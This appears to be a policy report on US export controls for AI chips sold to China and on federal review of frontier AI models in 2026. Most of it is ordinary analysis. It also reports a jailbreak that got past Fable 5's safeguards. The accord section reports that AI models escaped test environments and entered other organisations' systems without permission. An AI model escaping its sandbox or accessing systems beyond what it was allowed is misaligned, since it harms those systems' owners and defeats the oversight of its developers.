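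In August, Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and that he had first asked for 20 per cent. AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. A voluntary payment might avoid both prohibitions, but a company has little choice if it cannot sell without paying. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it.

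There turned out to be little revenue to share. Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, and a 15 per cent share of that would be about $7.5 million.

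### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X in China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. BIS put this into effect with the January rule, which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips exported to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip had to have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and already be on sale in the United States.

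The H200 combines the processor of the H100, which BIS first restricted in 2022, with larger and faster memory. Chinese companies could therefore apply to buy a chip slightly better than one of the original targets of the controls. This table applies the TPP formula to the speeds that manufacturers publish, without sparsity:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Position for China after January 2026 |
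|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Licence required since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia Rubin | About 140,000 | 22,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, and Rubin, the newest of these chips, has almost nine times the TPP of the H200. The gap between what Chinese and American customers can buy will therefore widen with each generation as long as BIS keeps the current ceiling.

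The rule also limits the total computing power of each product exported to China and Macau to half of what American customers have received of that product since its launch. If Americans had bought a million H200s, for example, Chinese customers could buy 500,000. Each product has its own limit, so the rule sets no overall limit on China's purchases. Nvidia designed the H20 for China and had few American customers for it, if any, so this limit would make it hard for the H20 to qualify for the more lenient review that the far stronger H200 receives.

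Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Before export, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states.

Other conditions concern the buyer. Military and weapons users may not receive the chips or use them remotely. The applicant must describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks and name any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. A buyer that rents out the chips may not share model weights trained on them with anyone not covered by the application unless BIS permits it.

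Under the rule, a cloud company in Shanghai must therefore accept customer checks and limits on model weights that no general federal rule imposes on a cloud company in Virginia. But these conditions are much harder to enforce in Shanghai. The rule relies heavily on statements that the buyer gives to the exporter, and although BIS promises to confirm the information routinely, American inspectors cannot freely enter a Chinese data centre.

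BIS wrote that the conditions should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed" American capabilities or supply. This is a much weaker aim than the one officials adopted in 2022, which was to keep as large a lead as possible. The new standard would allow China to close most of the gap.

### How the government collected its share

The 25 per cent payment does not appear in the January rule, but the rule makes it possible by requiring the chips to pass through the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS kept its presumption of denial for chips shipped directly from there to China. To qualify for case-by-case review, Nvidia must first bring the chips into the United States, where the laboratory tests them and the government charges a 25 per cent import tariff.

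Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff took effect in parallel with the revised policy and covered chips with the same performance thresholds. The tariff's legal basis is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. An import tariff does not violate the wording of the ban on export taxes, although a court might consider the tariff's purpose. The tariff raises money but does not make the chips less useful to the Chinese military.

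### What Chinese companies received

Sales began slowly. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Roll Call dates the licences to May 2026. In its second quarter, Nvidia earned less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue from H200 sales in China. Its licensed sales there rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. That was still only 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter.

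By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), also from Reuters, cites two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. A July report had said that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and only for training, because they wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference.

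American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips that arrived there legally had already passed the American controls. But the size of the stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At roughly $30,000 a chip, 600,000 H200s would cost $18 billion, while Nvidia's reported H200 sales in China over the two quarters came to less than $3.4 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the chips as sold, some may have come from other sellers, or the figure of 600,000 may be wrong.

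On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and expected no revenue from them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) presents the halt as Nvidia's choice to avoid further trouble in Washington, but China's import limits would have been a sufficient reason. BIS had not repealed the January rule, so the United States was still willing to consider applications for licences that Nvidia no longer planned to use.

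Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export limits. The orders were worth more than $35 billion at list price.

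### Smuggling and the allegations against Nvidia

In November 2026, Nvidia's board opened an investigation in response to reports that Chinese intelligence might have targeted the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, through a personal relationship. Huang resigned that month but returned to his post by early December. IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported on 11 November that no finding had established that he knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that anyone had obtained company secrets. China called the accusations groundless.

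The more important allegation for chip policy concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore-based data-centre company suspected of giving Chinese firms access to Nvidia chips. The woman in the reports about Huang was a Megaspeed executive. In a prepared statement to House investigators on 1 December, Huang said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) includes Representative Gregory Meeks's account that, by the end of the interview, Huang had accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there.

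Huang repeated the admission to a Senate committee two days later. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, quote him as saying, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers. He did not admit that Nvidia had broken the law, and he said he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Congressional investigators were still at work in early December.

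Much depends on what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed, or avoided finding out. Nvidia points out that Commerce never put Megaspeed on the Entity List or sent an is-informed letter about it, and that Nvidia voluntarily stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. But Commerce investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May. House Republicans also say that Huang did not know or could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, or why the sales had stopped. Gioino observes that if officials had suspected Megaspeed since 2024 without formally warning Nvidia, Huang's defence is stronger and Lutnick's position is weaker.

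Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks separately allege that Nvidia received licences to export hundreds of thousands of chips to China, including to companies with reported links to the Chinese military. Nvidia has said that the Chinese military has not bought its chips. If the senators are right, the officials who approved the licences would be at least partly at fault.

Nvidia has responded with tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, which helps verify the identity and location of its chips. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt the software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for American government audits. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might refuse it. Like other location checks, the software does not show who is renting a chip.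 Huang said that knowing the final users of rented chips was "a real problem" because they were not Nvidia's customers.

### How much computing power China gained

Nvidia's revenue gives a rough estimate of what the H200 licences added. At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 H200s, or fewer if the total includes other equipment. Multiplying the number of chips by the TPP of each allows a comparison with the larger quantities reported and with Chinese production. For the latter, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of them had been its leading 910C, with a TPP of about 12,800, the figures would be:

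| Quantity | Chips | Total TPP (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales, quarter to 25 October 2026 | 80,000 | 1.3 |
| Upper limit on Chinese import approvals, as reported in July | 200,000 | 3.2 |
| Reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 9.5 |
| Huawei's maximum output in 2025 | 200,000 | 2.6 |

On these figures, the quarter's licensed sales added about half as much computing power as Huawei's maximum output for 2025. They also involved fewer chips than the 140,000 that Grunewald and Fist estimated smugglers had brought into China in 2024. But if the Chinese government released the whole Hong Kong stockpile, the gain would be nearly four times Huawei's 2025 maximum. Huawei has probably increased production since then, which would make the H200s less important.

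How the chips are divided also affects what they can train. A company with 10,000 H200s at 40 per cent utilisation would need about 290 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the size that once triggered reporting in the United States. A single cluster of 80,000 would need about 37 days. The licensed chips, scattered among several companies, are therefore useful for research and smaller models but poorly suited to matching the largest American training runs.

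The graphics cards could add more. If each RTX Pro 5500 has a TPP just under 2,400, the level at which controls on data-centre chips generally begin, 3 million of them would provide up to 7.2 billion TPP. So far the cards have only been ordered. They are poorly suited to large training runs because they lack the fast links of Nvidia's data-centre chips, but they could still run trained models for large numbers of users.

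These numbers exclude chips rented abroad. Technopolis News reports signs that all the leading Chinese models were trained on restricted Blackwell chips. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer it cites, thinks the training may have happened in data centres outside China. If so, the H200 licences had less effect on the best Chinese models than the gap in the rules that BIS tried to close in November 2026.

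### The arguments over the sales

Trump said that the new policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This claim rests on Lutnick's argument about dependence. AI developers write much of their software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to another manufacturer's takes time and money. Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips have less reason to switch to Huawei, which then loses revenue and experience working with demanding customers.

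Huang made a similar case for competing in China with older chips, and in April 2026 he called giving up the market "a disservice to our country". Supporters also argue that Chinese revenue pays for American research, but this is unconvincing at the current level of sales. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the same quarter that it earned $2.4 billion from licensed chips in China, so it was not short of money for research. The argument would be stronger if Chinese sales reached $50 billion a year, Huang's estimate of the potential market.

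Critics reply that the sales give up the advantage the controls were meant to protect. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer accused Trump of negotiating away national security, and Warren objected to technology executives having a say in export policy. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026) argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. The White House answers, correctly, that the Biden administration also let Nvidia sell some chips to China, but those chips were much weaker than the H200 in TPP, in their links to other chips, or both.

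The Chinese government's behaviour seriously weakens the argument about dependence. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University told Technopolis News that the government would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's. Officials allow some H200s for training but steer inference towards Chinese processors, so China can use American chips where its own are weakest and still keep a large market for Huawei. This policy has also limited the harm critics feared, because China has imported far fewer H200s than American officials were willing to let it buy.

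## How federal review of frontier models returned in 2026

In May 2026 the Commerce Department licensed sales of H200 chips to Chinese companies. The next month it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest AI models, and Anthropic had to switch the models off for Americans as well. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that set up a voluntary review of such models and disclaimed any compulsory licensing.

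### Concern over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to a small group of partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could use the model for defence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with financial executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

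The government soon began to influence who could use the model. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, on national-security grounds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but officials did not scrutinise its wider release as closely.

Some officials wanted a formal system. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

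### The order Trump cancelled in May

The White House drafted a milder plan that let developers volunteer their most advanced models for security agencies to test up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony while technology executives were travelling to it.

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump had spoken since the previous evening with Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the venture capitalist David Sacks. Sacks had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March and had indicated earlier that week that he would not oppose the plan. But according to a Politico story that Kahn cites, he then told Trump that voluntary testing would work as licensing in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Musk and Zuckerberg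 run companies that develop advanced models, so they also had a commercial reason to avoid delays. Semafor adds that the opponents found allies at the National Economic Council and among the vice president's staff. Trump told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

Other Trump supporters wanted stricter rules. More than 60 of them, including former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, had signed an open letter that week urging Trump to test and approve powerful models before release. The agencies also disagreed about who should test the models. Commerce wanted its testing centre, CAISI, to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take over.

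Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The main change was to cut the review period from 90 days to 30, and Sacks then dropped his opposition, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to design the review. They had to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

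A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the order sets no date for a general one. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order also does not define trusted partners, so a model could stay within a small group indefinitely. However, a developer that wants to sell to the public has a strong reason to refuse such a restriction, and the order gives officials no power to impose it.

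Under one clause of the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The order did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls against a model.

The new review differs from the 2023 reporting requirement in almost every respect:

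| | 2023 reporting requirement | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training | Cyber capability above a classified threshold |
| Who applies the threshold | The developer | The NSA director |
| Timing | Before and during training | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| What the government receives | Written reports, including test results | Access to the model |
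| Main dangers covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, theft of weights | Cyberattacks |
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |

Unlike a fixed compute threshold, a capability threshold keeps up with better algorithms. But developers cannot calculate in advance whether a model will qualify, and they cannot look up a classified threshold. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a simpler measure of compute or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review. Export rules already work similarly, since BIS publishes the chip speeds that require a licence.

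The review also comes later than the 2023 requirement, under which officials could have learned about a large training run months before it ended. By the time a developer prepares to release a model, its staff may have been using it for some time, and thieves may have had a chance to steal it. Officials can learn more from testing a model directly than from written answers, which partly makes up for the delay.

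The order covers a narrower range of dangers. A model that could help design a pathogen but had only ordinary hacking skills would not qualify. CAISI can still test for other national-security risks under separate voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Because of these agreements, CSIS expected the order to make little practical difference. The NSA does add classified knowledge of cyberattacks, which CAISI's experts do not necessarily have.

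It is unclear whether the agencies have the staff for the work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps design the tests, had lost a third of its employees under Trump, according to the Brennan Center. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets. It also warns that a voluntary review will miss some models if major developers decline to take part.

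On 5 June Trump signed the related National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which mainly concerns the government's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs security agencies to give their staff broad access to the most advanced models and to adopt only systems that are reliable and controllable. It also directs them to help companies protect data centres and advanced AI technology. That help could make models harder to steal, but the memorandum does not set a minimum security standard for developers.

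### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Anthropic needed an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

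Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, though American users could in principle have kept their access. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

Separating users by nationality would have been hard even with more time, because many people reach a model through another company's software and never open an account with the model's developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to check whether foreign employees or contractors could reach the models indirectly, for example through coding tools or automated agents. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

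The government's reasons came mostly from unnamed officials. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an official said the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks. Another official, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company for not taking the warnings seriously.

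In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said such assessments were CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter before Commerce sent it, and said they did not need to.

Anthropic rejected almost all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the jailbreak as narrow and said it had revealed a few minor flaws, all of them already known. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that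 officials had first called without giving details and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5.

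Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but its claim is specific enough for other experts to check. If the claim is right, the ban offered little protection, because foreign attackers could have used the other models instead. The officials who spoke to Fox Business described a more serious jailbreak that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. The public evidence does not settle which account is right, though Anthropic's is much more detailed.

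### The partial easing and the withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. Its Glasswing partners abroad had to wait longer, and Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

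Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding work. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

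For future models, the company also promised to give the government earlier access to the models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for government testing and research. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "approve" suggests a licensing decision, although the order had disclaimed any licensing system.

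### Is using a model an export?

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter relied on a legal power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence.

The rule about military intelligence applies to certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. The statute on emerging technologies requires interagency review and public notice, and on 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

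A more basic doubt is whether a foreigner who uses a model receives an export at all. When someone in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5, a data centre computes the answer and returns it as text, so the user never receives the model's weights or source code. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export unless it transfers technology or source code.

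Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes two further arguments against the government. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone does not count as its release. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Commerce's best reply is probably that access lets rivals copy a model through "distillation", in which a developer sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned about Chinese companies doing this. But most users don't do this, and the export rules already allow a similar risk, that someone will reconstruct source code from object code.

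Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a single answer from a model could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. That might justify controlling some answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, also makes the government's position harder to defend, because much of the bill was unnecessary if Lutnick's interpretation was right.

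Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which makes a ruling on the central question less likely. The legal case for the letter looks weak, but Anthropic could not safely ignore a threat of criminal penalties while waiting for a court to decide.

### An export control as a domestic brake

The letter formally restricted foreigners, but its main effect in the United States was to take an American product away from American customers. The reported danger also had little to do with nationality. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and would have kept his access if Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality. The official wanted time to strengthen the government's defences, which is also a reason to delay the model for everyone.

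This episode is strong evidence that officials used the legal tools they had. Congress had given the government no general power to recall an unsafe AI model, and compliance with the new executive order was voluntary. Export law let Commerce act the same day, without public notice or other departments' agreement. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls export controls a "blunt tool" for this purpose because they were designed for goods and information that move between countries.

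The Diffusion rule's control on closed model weights, which BIS never enforced, would have been more predictable because its threshold was public. But it would not have stopped Fable 5's release, because it covered sending the weights abroad and did not mention ordinary use.

### The August framework

OpenAI faced similar pressure without receiving a letter. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request, and chief executive Sam Altman called the delay "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

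In early August, the White House finished the framework required by Executive Order 14409. It invited companies to discuss the framework on 4 August but gave the public no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. This gave large companies an advantage, because they could prepare for a review whose terms their smaller competitors had not seen. Leaving out open-source developers may also weaken the review, since nobody can recall an open model after its release.

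The selection of trusted partners was equally opaque. De Mooy estimated in August that about 100 organisations had early access to models, with no published criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres check these assessments. These centres already hold defence contracts and have secure facilities, so they could check the assessments without making the tests public.

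The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). As of early December, there is no public list of the models the NSA has designated, and it is not known how long reviews take or whether they have delayed any release. De Mooy cites a report that the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. The best-documented interventions, against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, both took place before the framework was complete, so they may be a poor guide to how it works.

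### Voluntary review or licensing?

Critics on the left and right argue that the voluntary review is really a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, sees the June letter as an implicit threat to every developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a similar conclusion and says that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". Sacks had warned Trump of this outcome in May, but it came about through export law, which the cancelled order would not have changed.

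Kessler's testimony supports the critics. When a House member asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, which is also easier to explain if OpenAI feared similar treatment. But it may have had other reasons to cooperate, since it had supported government testing before the letter.

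Federal review gives companies less certainty than licensing does, because a company that obtains a licence can usually rely on it. Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, which exposed the company to government demands, but Commerce still restricted the model three days after its release.

De Mooy suggests ways to make the process fairer. A developer could release its model when the review period ended, unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. The developer would receive written reasons for any restriction and could appeal to another authority. Under these changes, the government could still stop a dangerous release.

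### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump now prefers for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

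1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent the model from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company acts on them.

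The accord responds to a series of safety failures. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also reported models going beyond their test environments.

The accord's terms follow the safety rationale more closely than Executive Order 14409 does. It applies during training, covers more than cyberattacks and treats a model's own behaviour as a possible danger. But it has no legal force, and none of its four layers requires a company to report to the government. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting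 responsibility.

The accord may still have an indirect legal effect. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. The Federal Trade Commission could also bring a deception case against a company that breaks a public promise to follow the accord.

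## Chip bills and AI oversight bills in Congress

The chip controls, the 2023 reporting requirement and the model reviews of 2026 all came from the executive branch. Congress had passed the statutes behind them, but since 2022 it had enacted neither a new chip control nor a law on frontier models. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, put the number of AI bills in the two chambers in the dozens by September. On 5 December the main ones stood as follows:

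| Bill | Lead sponsors | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Banks (Republican) | Passed the Senate in 2025; dropped from the final defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Banks, Mast (Republicans) | Leaders agreed to add it to the 2026 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Cotton (Republican) | Leaders agreed to add it to the 2026 defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Ricketts (Republican), Schumer (Democrat) | Leaders agreed to add it to the 2026 defence bill |
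| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Introduced in the Senate |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican) | Introduced in the House |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Introduced |

### What the chip bills would require

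The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China or other countries of concern. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. House and Senate negotiators dropped it that December, after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

Part of the idea survived in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, which makes exporters certify that their sales to China will not delay American orders. Senator Jim Banks credits his bill for this requirement in a press release that WBIW published as *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). But BIS can drop the requirement from its own rule at any time, which it could not do if the requirement were in a statute.

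The AI Overwatch Act, also sponsored by Banks, would ban sales of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by its chairman, Brian Mast, 42 to 2 in January 2026. According to Faisal, the ban in the agreed measure covers Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Congress would also have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The measure includes language on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, the subject of the Remote Access Security Act.

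The Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports of less advanced chips would not reduce American supply, break existing limits on buyers and uses, or give unauthorised parties remote access. According to WBIW, the bill would also forbid blanket approvals, so exporters would need licences for all such sales.

Much of this is already BIS policy, and Banks presents his bill as writing President Trump's restrictions into law. The H200 would remain available case by case. The main change is that the president could no longer offer Blackwell chips in a trade deal while the ban lasted, or reverse course as quickly as he did on the H20.

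If the ban took effect this month, it would expire in June 2028, when Blackwell chips would have been on the market for about three and a half years. The H200 had been on sale for less than two years when Trump approved it for China, so without an extension Congress might only postpone the same decision.

The 30-day window is probably weaker than it sounds. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress has had a similar procedure for foreign arms sales since the 1970s and has never stopped a sale with it. The window could still reveal licences, since export law generally keeps applications confidential.

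Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act aims to curb chip smuggling. Roll Call reports that it would require location tracking on advanced chips and make exporters notify the government if a chip has been diverted or tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version 42 to 0 in March 2026.

The House committee's text gives officials more choice than the phrase "location tracking" suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which can consist of software, firmware, hardware or physical measures. Periodic inspections at the buyer's site would qualify. Commerce would have a year to require such a mechanism, "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible on the day the bill became law. The department could therefore use existing methods instead of waiting for chips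 with new hardware.

Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, sensibly objects that inspectors need to arrive at random or with very little notice, because an owner who expects them can move smuggled chips in or out of the building. The word "periodic" does not require surprise visits, though it does not rule them out. The one-year deadline is also longer than the one in the bill's first version, from May 2025. Smugglers could continue at the pace Grunewald and Fist estimated until the requirement took effect, although Commerce could act sooner.

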